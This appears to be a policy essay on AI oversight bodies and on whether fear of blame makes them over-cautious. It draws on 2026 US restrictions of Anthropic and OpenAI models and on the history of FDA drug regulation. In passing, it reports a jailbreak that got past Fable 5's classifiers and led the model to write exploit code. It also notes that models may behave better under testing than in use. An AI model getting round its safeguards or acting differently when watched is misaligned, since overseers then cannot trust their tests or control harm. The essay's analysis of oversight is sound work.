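# Designing AI Oversight Bodies So That Fear of Blame Does Not Distort Their Decisions

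## Who can hold back an AI model and who is blamed when something goes wrong

An AI oversight body is a public or private organisation that tests, approves, restricts or investigates advanced AI models. It deals mainly with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which are built by a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Britain and the United States announced the first government testing institutes in November 2023. Those institutes could examine a model but had no power to stop its release. The US government first forced a frontier model off the market in June 2026.

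Officials who decide whether to hold back an AI model face lopsided consequences. If they let a dangerous model through, journalists and legislators will want to know who approved it, whereas holding back a harmless one does a little harm to each of many people, most of whom never hear about it. Scholars of regulation have argued for decades over whether this imbalance distorts regulators' decisions, and the same question now applies to AI.

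An oversight body may have up to four jobs. It may test models, often before release, and report what they can do and how well their safeguards hold. It may permit releases, in which case a developer needs its approval before releasing a model, much as a drug company needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. It may have the power to order a halt, which means restricting or withdrawing a model that is already out or about to come out. And it may investigate incidents to establish what went wrong.

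An oversight body's exposure to blame depends on its job. A body that grants permits is on record as approving every release. A body that can only order halts is on record only for the models it stops, since it lets the others through by taking no action. Testers neither approve nor halt models, but critics can still fault them for a danger their tests missed. Investigators start work after the harm, and their findings largely determine which of the others is blamed.

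Whoever decides whether to release a model can make two kinds of mistake. A wrongful approval releases a model that turns out to be dangerous. For example, a body might approve a model whose safeguards look sound, only for a criminal gang to get around them with clever prompts within a month and use the model to break into a hospital's network. A wrongful refusal blocks, delays or restricts a model that was safe enough to release. For example, the body might delay a safe model for three months, during which a hospital's technicians miss a software flaw that the model would have found. The delay may harm patients as much as the wrongful approval, but only the break-in can be traced to an official who signed off on the model.

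No frontier model is free of risk, so somebody has to decide how much risk a model can pose and still count as "safe enough." In the summer of 2026, the US government acted before anyone had decided this.

### The American restrictions of June and July 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of models' hacking ability and design a voluntary framework for government access. The National Security Agency (NSA) would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. One clause bars reading these provisions as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. The order therefore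 provided for testing but gave agencies no new power to permit or halt a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a major developer could decline to take part.

A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a few partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the general public with added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable then identified software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

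Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the government learned of the jailbreak on June 11, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call on an unrelated subject. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had been leading the response to Mythos because he feared for the financial system. Accounts of the next day differ. An administration official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the government spent hours early that Friday trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat.

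At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model without a government licence. The restriction included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick's power came from export-control law, which covers goods and technology that leave the country and also technology given to foreigners on American soil. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identified the likely basis as a 2018 statute that lets the Commerce Department privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but never one this broad. Charlie Bullock,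 a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground". S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none. By contrast, the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications. The executive order had created no licensing power, but it had left existing powers in place, including the one Lutnick used.

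The government did not publish the letter, and its officials gave somewhat different reasons for the decision. Kessler said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, had evaluated the risks of spreading the model, and that the decision rested on this evaluation, not on a phone call. A senior official quoted in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* emphasised Anthropic's conduct, saying the company had brushed off the concerns. Officials also said that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking ability of Mythos through Fable. Tom's Hardware reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said Anthropic had refused a fix. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of having already used the jailbreak. There was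 also distrust before Fable came out. By one account in Herrera and Nolan's article, the NSA had already been pressing for emergency controls after Anthropic gave more organisations access to Mythos.

Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it described the vulnerabilities as few, minor and already known, and said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It later reported that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic had a large financial interest in that conclusion, but it named the models so others could check, while the government's evidence stayed private. An outsider cannot tell from this record whether June 12 was a wrongful refusal. Within days, each side was publicly blaming the other, and the official who spoke of "recklessness"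 did so anonymously.

On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned to the public on July 1. In a letter that Reuters saw and DW described, Lutnick tied the decision to promises from Anthropic, including one to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless coding requests. The classifier can therefore make the same two errors on a smaller scale. Anthropic added that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it fits poorly with Kessler's account, which attributed the risk assessment to CAISI.

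By then, the White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy had asked a second company, OpenAI, to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. A source said the offices made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

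This time the government made a request instead of issuing an order, and OpenAI began a limited preview on June 26. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent customers' names to the government, which gave feedback. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected to making this process the default because it kept the best tools from ordinary users and from people who defend computer systems. The company also reported that the model had found bugs in two web browsers' code but had not produced a complete working attack on its own, which left it below OpenAI's own "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

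After further testing by CAISI, OpenAI announced on July 7 that it would make the model generally available two days later. A source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies.

By the White House's account, no official had approved GPT-5.6 or refused it in the preceding two weeks, so no official would have been to blame for approving it if it had proved dangerous. Yet the government that made the request to OpenAI had just shut down a rival's flagship product. In July, Kessler himself told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they avoided the voluntary route.

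### Ball's argument that a government without a standard will say no

In late June, with both companies' models still under restriction, Dean Ball published *What Should Be Done* in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Ball had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and co-written its AI Action Plan. When he wrote the essay, he was at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, and was about to leave for OpenAI. FAI's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) gave his starting date as July 6, and Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) described a job shaping the company's policy on frontier AI. He stated that the essay did not represent OpenAI's views, but his future employer had a model waiting for release.

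Ball argued that the executive order had created a licensing system in all but name, and that nobody knew what it took to get a licence. Even officials, he wrote, did not know which safeguards would make them comfortable with the public release of a model as capable as Mythos. He predicted that they would refuse every developer's request until some standard gave them a sense that the models were safe. He saw little prospect of a good standard soon. The administration had dismissed a new head of CAISI, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, within days of hiring him, and the remaining staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the spring's crisis. Ball added that even a standard written the next day might be irrelevant by September.

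He thought delay was harmful for two reasons. A developer earns back much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so each lost week matters. Developers also watch large numbers of people use the model to learn how to loosen clumsy safeguards without making them less effective, and a restricted release prevents this.

Even an official who did not care about blame would hesitate to clear a model without knowing what counts as safe. Fear of blame would make the hesitation worse, because without a written standard the official would have nothing to cite afterwards to defend the decision.

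Ball called the security concerns serious and said he had raised them himself while in government. In June Senator Mark Warner told the Senate Banking Committee that, according to the head of the NSA, Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who quoted Warner in Persuasion, noted that experts later qualified that description. Anthropic's own assessment is reason enough for concern, since the company rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable was the same model behind a barrier, and Anthropic had said openly that a perfect barrier was probably impossible and that someone would probably eventually find a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. An official who had heard the NSA's briefing and could not yet tell a narrow jailbreak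 from a broad one had reasonable grounds to say no for a few weeks.

The delay lasted a few weeks. Taken literally, Ball's prediction failed almost at once, since Fable and GPT-5.6 were both on general release by July 9 with no published standard. A narrower version holds up better, because the government's first response in both cases was to hold the model back. Meetings and retesting, for which both companies sent engineers to Washington, persuaded it to change its mind. No company could have read the requirements in advance and met them. Two cases in one month are weak evidence for a general rule about governments.

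### Powers in December 2026

The United States still has no agency charged with licensing or recalling AI models. CAISI tests models with the developers' consent, and the Commerce Department can use export controls, as it did in June. The testing framework that Trump ordered was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, wrote on December 2 that the executive branch was improvising with laws written for other purposes, and that bills in Congress and proposals for an industry-funded regulator had not been adopted. States have gone further. California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and an Illinois law will soon require them to hire independent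 auditors.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a strong reputation as a tester but no power to compel anyone. In November, a House of Commons committee said that the state cannot demand access to a model or restrict or halt an unsafe one, as reported in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Developers can decline testing, and Anthropic did so with Mythos 5.1, which Mondaq described as a first for a major model. A clause that ministers added to a cybersecurity bill in October would change this slightly. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presented the clause as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen, whereas Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read it as broad discretion to inspect developers, require tests and impose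 sanctions. MPs debated the bill in late November, and Miller, in *Cyber security*, pointed out that the clause covers incidents in which people lose oversight or control of an AI agent, so it would exclude most near misses.

The British government has so far preferred requests to legal requirements. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. In early December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law that would force developers to accept testing because Britain might lose access to models built abroad, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, developers had already delayed or withheld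 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows the European Commission, working through its AI Office, to demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model itself. The Commission can also call on the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a developer that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need permission before releasing a frontier model. Enforcement of these provisions was due to begin in August 2026. Legislators have amended the Act since adopting it.

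## The argument that fear of blame makes regulators too cautious

A regulator is too cautious if it refuses or delays more than a fair weighing of mistaken approvals and mistaken refusals would justify. AI oversight bodies are too new to have much of a record, so most of the evidence on whether fear of blame causes over-caution comes from the regulation of medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has decided which new drugs can be sold since 1938, and for more than 50 years economists have accused it of holding back good ones. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) recounts Milton Friedman's 1973 argument that regulators worry only about mistaken approvals.

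The argument has four premises:

1. When an official approves a dangerous product, people see the harm and can trace it to the approval.
2. When an official refuses a safe product, hardly anyone sees the harm.
3. Officials make decisions partly to avoid blame.
4. No other pressure pushes them back towards approval.

The economics site Econlib called this imbalance "asymmetric accountability" in May 2026. If all four premises are true, even competent and well-meaning officials will be too cautious, so hiring better people won't fix the problem.

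### How blame changes the decision

Suppose an AI model has a probability p of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, releasing it does harm H. If it is safe, releasing it brings benefit B. Holding it back brings neither. On average, releasing the model gains (1 − p)B and costs pH, so society should release it when the gain is larger, which works out as:

p < B / (B + H)

If the harm would be nine times as large as the benefit (B = 1, H = 9), society should release the model as long as the chance of danger is below 10%.

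Now suppose the official who decides cares only about blame. Let a be the blame for each unit of harm after a wrongful approval, and b the blame for each unit of benefit lost through a wrongful refusal. Releasing the model brings expected blame of p × aH, and refusing it brings (1 − p) × bB. The official therefore releases it when:

p < bB / (bB + aH)

If critics blame the official a tenth as much for lost benefits as for harm (a = 1, b = 0.1), the threshold falls from 10% to about 1.1%. Releasing a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous would be worth 0.5 on average, half as much as releasing one known to be safe. But the official can expect blame of 0.45 for releasing it and 0.095 for refusing, so the official refuses.

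The threshold depends only on the ratio of b to a. If critics became ten times as harsh about both kinds of error, the threshold would not move, so fear of blame produces over-caution only when the blame is lopsided. Each weight combines how often outsiders notice an error with how severely they punish the errors they notice. If they noticed 90% of wrongful approvals and 9% of wrongful refusals and punished both equally, the ratio would again be 0.1.

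Real officials presumably also care about the public. An official who cared equally about the public's interest and avoiding blame would have a threshold of about 5.8%, still well below 10%. All these numbers are illustrative. The direction of the effect follows from the algebra, but its size depends on weights that are very hard to measure.

### Which mistakes people notice

Drug disasters can be highly visible. The best known is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe around 1960. Doctors could connect the drug to the injuries because these were unusual and appeared within months. More generally, toxicologists know where to look for harm from a drug. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) gives the example of liver damage, which researchers have studied long enough to have standard ways of measuring the risk.

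Slower harms are harder to blame on anyone. An official who approves a drug with a slow or common side effect may have retired by the time anyone asks about it. Malladi points out that the American public came to understand the opioid crisis decades after it began, long after regulators had made their initial decisions. People also don't always look for these harms. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies had been completed five years later.

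The standard example of a hidden harm is the FDA's delay in approving beta blockers, drugs for heart disease and high blood pressure. According to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, the FDA first approved the beta blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites estimates that these and related delays cost thousands of lives a year, and calls the people who die waiting an "invisible graveyard". Nobody could name these patients, but researchers could estimate how many died, partly because Europeans already had the drug. A refusal is therefore easier to criticise when another country has already approved the product.

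As further evidence of over-caution, the same essay describes a 1988 protest in which more than 1,000 AIDS patients and activists gathered outside the FDA's headquarters to demand experimental treatments. The protesters may well have been right about the treatments, but the protest also counts against the idea that harm from refusal is invisible. AIDS patients had organised, and they knew that they were ill and which drugs were being tested, whereas someone who was going to have a heart attack in 1975 knew neither.

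The value of b therefore varies from case to case. It was probably very high in 2020, when nearly everyone was waiting for a Covid vaccine. Regulators sped up vaccine approval that year, and *Peltzman Revisited* rated the net benefits as unprecedented. For AI, b should be higher when an official withdraws a model than when the official blocks one that nobody has used, because users of a withdrawn model know what they have lost, as Anthropic's customers did when it switched off Fable 5 on June 12.

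### The 1962 drug law and the tightening of rules

The economist Sam Peltzman produced the most influential early estimate of what strict drug regulation costs. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on expensive new drugs that were often of doubtful value. His bill might well have failed without the thalidomide disaster. The version passed in 1962 required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, removed the time limit on the FDA's decisions and gave the agency control over clinical testing.

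Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas a year between 1951 and 1962, but only 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970. To test whether something other than the law explained the fall, he built a statistical model from data for 1948 to 1962. It predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. For the years after 1962, the model predicted about 41 new drugs a year, roughly 25 more than companies introduced. A comparison with Britain also pointed to the law. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

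Peltzman then estimated what the missing drugs would have been worth to patients and subtracted the money that patients no longer wasted on useless ones. The net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5–10% on all drug purchases. He left safety for a longer study, so this figure does not include any disasters that the law prevented. His method relied heavily on what people were willing to pay for drugs, and the magazine Reason (1973) expected the FDA to attack this by disputing that consumers can judge whether a drug works. However, he got a similar answer when he used expert evaluations. Whether drug testing is too strict overall is still disputed.

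Even if Peltzman's estimate is right, it is poor evidence about fear of blame, because the fall in new drugs could have come entirely from the change in the law. Congress had told the FDA to demand more proof. An official with no fear of blame who applied the new law would have approved fewer drugs, and companies would have developed fewer because trials had become more expensive. Carpenter and Ezell make a related point about approval regulation, in which a product must pass tests and then get a regulator's permission before release. They write that its main cost lies in the experiments companies have to run, not in the agency's decision.

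Legislators fear blame too. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, describes American drug law as a ratchet that tightens after each disaster. The original law of 1906 let officials act against a product only once it was on sale. In 1937 a company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous relative of antifreeze without testing the mixture for toxicity, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring a safety review before sale, though a drug was still approved automatically if the FDA missed its deadline. After thalidomide, Congress tightened the law again. Crawford argues that rules rarely loosen because undoing one looks like not caring about safety.

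The 1962 law is an odd example of this account. The FDA had used its existing powers to keep thalidomide off the American market, so the old law had arguably worked. The 1962 law's best-known new requirement, proof of effectiveness, had nothing to do with birth defects. The disaster gave Kefauver the votes for a bill he had wanted for other reasons.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, sees a similar pattern in the history of technology, from the printing press to ChatGPT, but he argues that alarm alone can produce new rules before any disaster. Both writers concentrate on cases in which the rules tightened. Carpenter and Ezell note that many industries have been deregulated, and they see no evidence that regulation moves in only one direction. In some fields of medicine, the FDA now approves most new drugs based on early signs such as a shrinking tumour, without waiting to see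 whether patients live longer. Governments also still don't require approval before ordinary software goes on sale, despite decades of damaging hacks.

### Whether officials act on their fear

Research on blame began with politicians. Weaver (1986) argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that they care more about escaping blame than winning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. The tactics he listed include keeping awkward subjects off the agenda, finding scapegoats and passing the buck.

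Drug reviewers are not elected, so Weaver's argument applies to them only if politicians pass blame down to officials. Research by Poul Nielsen and Don Moynihan, described in The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants*, offers some evidence that they do. Elected officials who saw performance data became more willing to hold public managers responsible, but only when the results were poor. The researchers infer that managers who are blamed for bad results and get no credit for good ones have little reason to take risks, but their finding is about how politicians judge managers, not how managers make decisions.

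The evidence from studies of regulators themselves is more mixed. *Risk regulation under pressure* (Hood and Rothstein, 2001) examined six British systems for regulating risks and found that only three had come under substantial pressure to be more open. The organisations in those three reacted in different ways. Their behaviour partly fitted an effort to prevent blame in stages, and partly a theory that organisations carry on according to their own internal logic. So blame mattered, but the typical regulator was not constantly reacting to it.

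Weaver's list also shows that refusal is only one way to avoid blame. An official can also make it look as if nobody decided anything. The White House's denial that it had approved GPT-5.6 had this effect, intended or not, and the model still came out.

The most direct account of fear of blame causing delay comes from Henry Miller, a former FDA scientist whom Malladi quotes. Miller's team was ready to recommend a new type of insulin after four months. His supervisor objected that if anything went wrong later, people would say the agency had rushed, and "we'll be toast." This is a single recollection, but the supervisor gives fear of blame as his reason for objecting, which statistics on approval times cannot show.

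### Malladi's model of partial approval

Miller's supervisor wanted to delay the insulin, not ban it. Malladi, an economist, built a mathematical model that explains why a regulator who expects to be judged in hindsight might prefer such a half-measure.

The regulator in the model chooses a level of approval, y, between 0 and 1. A y of 0.3 could mean allowing sales in 30% of the market, or delaying approval long enough to lose 70% of the benefit. Whatever the regulator does, people eventually learn whether the product was good or bad, perhaps because another country has approved it. Critics then compare the decision with the best one in hindsight. If the product was bad, the size of the regulator's mistake is yH. If it was good, the mistake is (1 − y)B.

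The regulator has no idea how likely either outcome is, so the safest choice is the y that keeps the worst possible mistake as small as possible. Raising y makes one mistake bigger and the other smaller, and the best compromise is where they are equal:

yH = (1 − y)B, so y = B / (B + H)

With the earlier numbers (B = 1, H = 9), the regulator releases the product to a tenth of the market. Full approval risks a mistake of 9 and refusal risks a mistake of 1, while partial release risks at most 0.9. If critics count lost benefits at a tenth of their value, the share of the market that gets the product, y, falls to about 1.1%. This is the same fraction as the official's threshold above, but that threshold measures how much risk the official will accept.

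A regulator that had an estimate of the odds and cared only about the average quality of what people use would never choose a compromise like this. It would approve the product fully if it expected an improvement and refuse it otherwise. In Malladi's model, the regulator holds back even though it is not waiting for new information. As evidence, he notes that the FDA has taken from a week to 82 months to review a drug after the company had submitted all its evidence, although it eventually approves nearly all drugs that get this far. Some of that variation must arise because some drugs are harder to assess, so the range does not prove that reviewers were protecting themselves.

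The regulator in Malladi's model fears both kinds of mistake, yet it approves only half when harm and benefit are equally large and critics punish both mistakes equally. This also weakens the inference, often made by critics of the FDA, that delay shows officials fear only one kind of mistake.

In a fuller version, companies pay for their own trials and can hide the failures. The regulator sees only how much favourable evidence a company was willing to buy, which depends on how much approval is worth to the company compared with the cost of the evidence. A good product with a small market can therefore look the same as a bad one. If critics also blame the regulator for the costs it imposes on companies, the best rule grants some approval to a company that has shown no evidence. Malladi suggests this may be why regulators like "sandboxes", in which companies try out products on a limited scale.

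The two-week limited preview of GPT-5.6 looks like a partial approval of this kind. But CAISI was testing the model during the preview, so the government may have been waiting for results. Fear of blame would be a more convincing explanation if officials had restricted a release and learned nothing during the delay.

### Pressure to approve and the agency's reputation

The premise that nothing offsets the fear of wrongful approvals is the weakest of the four. Malladi notes that Congress may investigate the FDA for being slow to recall an unsafe drug, while patient groups attack it for being slow to approve a good one. Regulators of self-driving cars can expect both kinds of pressure.

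Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and authority on the FDA, built this kind of pressure into a model of the agency. In *Protection without Capture* (2004), a regulator repeatedly chooses between approving a product now and waiting to learn more about it, under political pressure that varies by product. Some waiting makes sense in this model even without blame, because the regulator is still learning. Waiting brings the agency more pressure when the consumers affected are better organised. Carpenter also argued that the rise of patient advocacy had made wrongful refusals more visible and brought the two errors closer to balance.

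Carpenter's broader explanation for the FDA's behaviour is reputation. He wrote that an agency with a strong reputation finds it easier to recruit good staff, resist budget cuts and win the programmes it wants. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in *Regulator Status*, said Carpenter's later book, *Reputation and Power*, starts from the claim that the FDA seeks to preserve and extend its reputation. Wanting to extend a reputation is different from fearing blame. Officials who only wanted to stay out of trouble would have little reason to seek a bigger role, whereas an agency that is building a name for rigour gains influence by being demanding. Carpenter and Ezell report that European drug regulators, once more relaxed than the FDA, moved towards American standards over time.

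A good reputation can also benefit the public. An Econlib reader objected that a bad approval makes people wary of similar drugs. If so, a wrongful approval does more harm than the injuries it causes directly, and the true H is larger than those injuries alone suggest. Raising H from 9 to 19 in the formula lowers society's threshold from 10% to 5%. Some of the caution that critics attribute to self-protection may therefore be a reasonable response to the risk of losing public trust.

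Both explanations predict a cautious FDA, so its caution is not evidence for one over the other, but they suggest different reforms. Protecting individual officials from dismissal would help if they fear for their careers, but would do little to change an agency that sees strictness as the source of its influence. Some delay may also have more ordinary causes. The same reader pointed out that the outside experts who advise the FDA on approvals are largely unpaid, and suggested paying them if the aim was to speed up their work.

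### How well the drug comparison fits AI

In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering releasing advanced models only after they had been "proven safe", like an FDA drug. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, soon played this down. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, written in response to Hassett, argued that an AI regulator would be over-cautious for the same reasons as the FDA, and that the damage would be worse because a delayed model could hold back the whole economy. It contrasted the 10–15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10–15 months for which an AI model often stays current. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the drug figure covers everything from discovery to registration, not just the time officials spend deciding. Still, a three-month delay would use up at least a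 fifth of the time such a model stays current.

Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful that the FDA's methods would work for AI at all. A drug is a specific molecule, so the FDA can collect data on thousands of patients who took the same one. But developers and their customers can change an AI model after release by training it further or connecting it to new tools. Each change may alter the risk and makes it unclear what the official approved. If a customer's modified version causes a disaster, the official can blame the modification rather than the approval. Journalists may not accept that defence, though, and an official who doubts they will has a reason to refuse any model that others could modify.

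Rejecting an AI model may also prevent less harm than rejecting a drug, because the model can still be stolen or somebody else can build a similar one. The formula assumed that holding a model back prevents all the harm. If a third of the harm would happen anyway, society's threshold rises from 10% to about 14%. An official concerned only with blame might not adjust their threshold, because critics are unlikely to blame the refusal for harm that happens later through theft.

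The biggest difficulty is measuring p. If 300 patients take a drug and none has liver failure, a statistician can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. Regulators have no comparable sample for estimating the chance that a new frontier model will contribute to a catastrophe. Carpenter and Ezell point out that testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined, as financial regulators did before 2008, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than in use. Testing has advanced since they wrote in 2024, especially for hacking, but measuring what a model can do still doesn't give regulators the probability of a disaster.

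Uncertainty about the danger makes it easier for fear of blame to influence a decision. An official who could honestly put the danger at anything from 0.5% to 15% can choose an estimate that supports a refusal, and nobody can prove the choice wrong. An official under pressure from a developer can likewise choose a low estimate. Carpenter and Ezell warn against moving straight from an imagined catastrophe to the strictest available response, but they do not claim that anyone has a reliable method for deciding what to do instead.

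Unlike patients waiting for a drug, AI developers are few and rich, know exactly when the government is delaying them, and complain in public, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did in June 2026. This clearly weakens the blame argument. If their complaints raised b from 0.1 to 0.5, the official's threshold would rise from 1.1% to about 5.3%. However, companies complain about their own losses, which may be a poor guide to what the public is missing. A hospital that would have used a blocked model to find a flaw in its network is still unlikely to hear about the delay.

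Developers might also criticize the government less under a permanent approval system. Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug companies have a strong incentive to behave well towards the FDA because they will need it to approve their next product. Anthropic attacked the government's reasoning when there was no regular licensing system, but a company with three models waiting for approval might hesitate to do the same.

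A company's wealth could affect how likely it is to suffer from a regulator's mistakes. In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting modelled a regulator that can veto a product from a company that knows more about the product than the regulator does. When testing is short, wrongful approvals are more likely for large companies, which can run tests more cheaply, and wrongful refusals fall mainly on small ones. When testing is long, the pattern reverses. Pre-release testing of AI models has so far taken weeks, compared with years for drugs. If that counts as short in the model's terms, an AI regulator could be both too lenient with the richest developers and too strict with their smaller competitors.

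## Telling excessive caution from warranted caution

An oversight body can have a high refusal rate without being over-cautious, because a fair weighing of both errors might justify every refusal. In the earlier example, the fair threshold was a 10% chance of danger. If a body receives ten models and blocks nine, each with a 20% chance of being dangerous, about seven of the nine will be safe on average. Critics could call those seven refusals wrongful, but the body was still right to block all nine, because nobody could tell which were safe. A body that approves nine models out of ten could be over-cautious if the one it blocked had only a 2% chance of being dangerous.

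To show that a decision was too cautious, a critic needs estimates of the chance of danger, the harm and the benefit. Some people reject this kind of weighing altogether. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, separates weak versions of the precautionary principle from extreme ones. The weak version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. An extreme version, from testimony to the US Senate in 2002, would block an activity until science shows that the damage will not happen. Under that rule no refusal could be excessive, because no benefit counts against the harm. Kaivanto finds the opposite extreme in a 2019 publication by the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a think tank, which argued that speculative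 worries should not hold back AI's concrete benefits.

### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

Irreparable harm affects people indefinitely, so H should usually be very large. If the harm would be 999 times the benefit, the fair threshold for refusing a model falls to a 0.1% chance that it is dangerous, and an official who refuses one with a 0.5% chance is being prudent.

Irreversibility also affects timing. An official who holds a model back today can release it next month, but nobody can undo a release that has led to an irreparable disaster. Kaivanto cites a 1974 paper by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher about whether to develop wilderness while people are still learning what it is worth. Development can't be reversed, so preserving the land has the added value of keeping both options open.

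The flexibility is only valuable if the official will learn something. Suppose an official is about to release a model but could run a test first. The test never raises a false alarm, and it catches a dangerous model with probability q. It prevents harm only if the model is dangerous and the test catches it, so waiting pays when:

p × q × H > cost of delay

Let p be 1%, q be 50% and the loss from delay be 2. If H is 1,000, the test prevents an average harm of 5, so the official should wait. If H is 100, it prevents only 0.5, so the official should release the model now. Waiting and releasing are equally good when H is 400.

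The same calculation shows when to stop testing. With H at 1,000, one clear result lowers the chance of danger from 1% to about 0.5%. A second, equally good and independent test would prevent an average harm of about 2.5, which is still more than the loss from delay. A third would prevent only about 1.25, which is less than that loss, so ordering it would be over-cautious. If q is zero, waiting is pointless however large the harm, and the official should decide without further delay.

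Delaying a release to test the model can make the release worthwhile. Suppose H is still 1,000 and the model would bring a benefit of 8 if safe. Releasing it immediately would lose about 2.1 on average, so the official should refuse to release it without a test. Testing it first and releasing it only if it passes would gain about 0.9 on average, after subtracting the loss from the delay.

People learn about a technology by using it as well as by testing it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models both kinds of learning and finds that restraint now is valuable because it preserves the chance to stop later. The paper nevertheless calls a 2023 open letter, which asked for a pause in "giant AI experiments", premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal by building them. The first reason is weak evidence that the signatories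 were over-cautious, since a gamble with a 5% chance of disaster usually turns out fine. The second is stronger, because it suggests that people would have learned less during a pause.

Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) found that when society can learn about the risks over time, the best policy is to adopt a technology gradually, typically slowly at first and then faster. A limited release therefore doesn't by itself show excessive caution. Malladi's regulator chooses one to avoid criticism in hindsight, but an official who fairly weighs the risks of too much and too little caution might also choose one, and would then widen it as good results came in.

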